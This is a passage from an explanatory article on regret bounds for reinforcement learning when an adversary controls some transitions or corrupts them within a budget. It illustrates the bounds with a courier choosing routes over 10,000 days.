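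$$q_k(s,a) = \sum_c \mu(s,a,c)\,\varrho_k(c).$$

For example, suppose a policy reaches the western ramp with probability 0.5, always drives onto the bridge there, and has only one road to take at junction Y on the far side. If the bridge leads to Y with probability 0.2 on one day and 0.9 on the next, the policy visits Y by this route with probability 0.1 on the first day and 0.45 on the second. The conditioned value is 0.5 on both days.

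A day's expected loss is the sum of $\mu(s,a,c)\,\varrho_k(c)\,\ell_k(s,a)$ over all states, actions and conditions. This sum is linear in $\mu$, and the set of possible $\mu$ never changes, so an O-REPS-style update works again, with $\varrho_k(c)\,\ell_k(s,a)$ as the loss.

When the agent visits $(s,a)$ under condition $c$, it divides the observed loss by an upper estimate of $\mu(s,a,c)$. On all other days it records zero. Such a visit has probability $\mu(s,a,c)\,\varrho_k(c)$, so the recorded value averages to about $\varrho_k(c)$ times the loss, and the agent doesn't have to estimate the adversary's probabilities separately.

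The price is a larger table. Each entry assumes that its own condition can occur, so the entries for one step can add up to $\bar S^m$ instead of 1. Up to logarithms and a term that hardly grows with $K$, the regret is of order

$$H\sqrt{\bar S^{2m+1}A^{m+1}K} + HS\sqrt{AK}.$$

The second term is the usual regret from learning the fixed transitions. If the adversarial steps are consecutive, the exponent of $\bar S$ falls to $m+2$. The paper's abstract has $m+1$, but its theorem and proof give $m+2$. Because the policies can depend on the condition, the guarantee holds even against comparators with memory.

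A separate algorithm handles consecutive adversarial steps and competes only with memoryless policies. At the first adversarial step, it picks a plan for the whole block, and its conditions record only that plan and the states where the block begins and ends. One pass through the block provides data on every plan that would have chosen the same actions in the states visited. The first term of the bound falls to $H\sqrt{\bar S^3A^{m+1}K}$, with no exponential dependence on the number of states.

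For the courier's 10,000 days, the first terms are as follows, without constants and logarithms.

| Consecutive adversarial steps | Comparators with memory | Memoryless comparators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24,000 | 24,000 |
| 2 | 83,000 | 42,000 |
| 3 | 288,000 | 72,000 |

The term for the fixed transitions is 69,300 in every case, so one adversarial bridge adds less to the bound than learning the rest of the map. By the third adversarial step, however, the bound against comparators with memory is far above the maximum possible loss of 100,000.

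The algorithm for comparators with memory takes time polynomial in $\bar S^m$ and $A^m$, while the algorithm for memoryless comparators has no efficient version yet. Schlisselberg and colleagues ask whether an agent with full information could achieve the best possible regret in time exponential only in $m$. The parity argument suggests that some exponential dependence is unavoidable, since it covers the case where every step is adversarial.

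Both algorithms require knowledge of which steps the adversary controls. If the courier knows only that there are two such steps, he can run a separate copy of the algorithm for each of the 36 possible pairs and use Exp3 to choose among them. A copy learns only on days when the courier follows it, so he must also pick copies at random on a share of the days proportional to $K^{-1/3}$. This adds regret of order $K^{2/3}$, which Schlisselberg and colleagues believe is not optimal.

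### Corruption budgets

Another way to weaken the adversary is to limit how much the map changes in total rather than where it changes. The *corruption* model has a fixed base map, and $C$ is the sum of the deviations from it over the whole run. The idea appeared early in the subject's history, when Yu and Mannor published a bound in 2009 that grows with the variation in the transitions.

According to Schlisselberg and colleagues, Jin and co-authors showed in 2023 that an agent can achieve regret of order

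$$\sqrt K + C,$$

showing only the dependence on $K$ and $C$, where the comparator faces the same altered maps as the agent. If roadworks scramble the whole map on 50 of the 10,000 days, the damage is therefore about as large as a fixed number of lost days per scrambled day, and the rest of the guarantee survives. There is no factor exponential in $H$.

Related work compares the agent's loss with the loss a policy would have incurred under the uncorrupted transition probabilities. Regret must then include an additive term of order $C$, because in a corrupted episode the agent may lose $H$ whatever it does, while the comparator's loss is still measured under the uncorrupted probabilities.

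The two restrictions suit different adversaries. If a company rearranges one bridge every day, $C$ grows in proportion to $K$ and the corruption bound allows linear regret, but the bound for one adversarial step still grows only as $\sqrt K$. Fifty days of citywide roadworks give a small $C$, but they affect every step, so a model with a few adversarial steps doesn't cover them.

When the company can change everything every day, neither restriction helps. The bound of Wang and colleagues still guarantees that the average regret tends to zero, which the corruption bound does not. But for the courier's ten-step days, $\sqrt{(\bar SA)^HK}$ falls below $K$ only after about 62 billion days.
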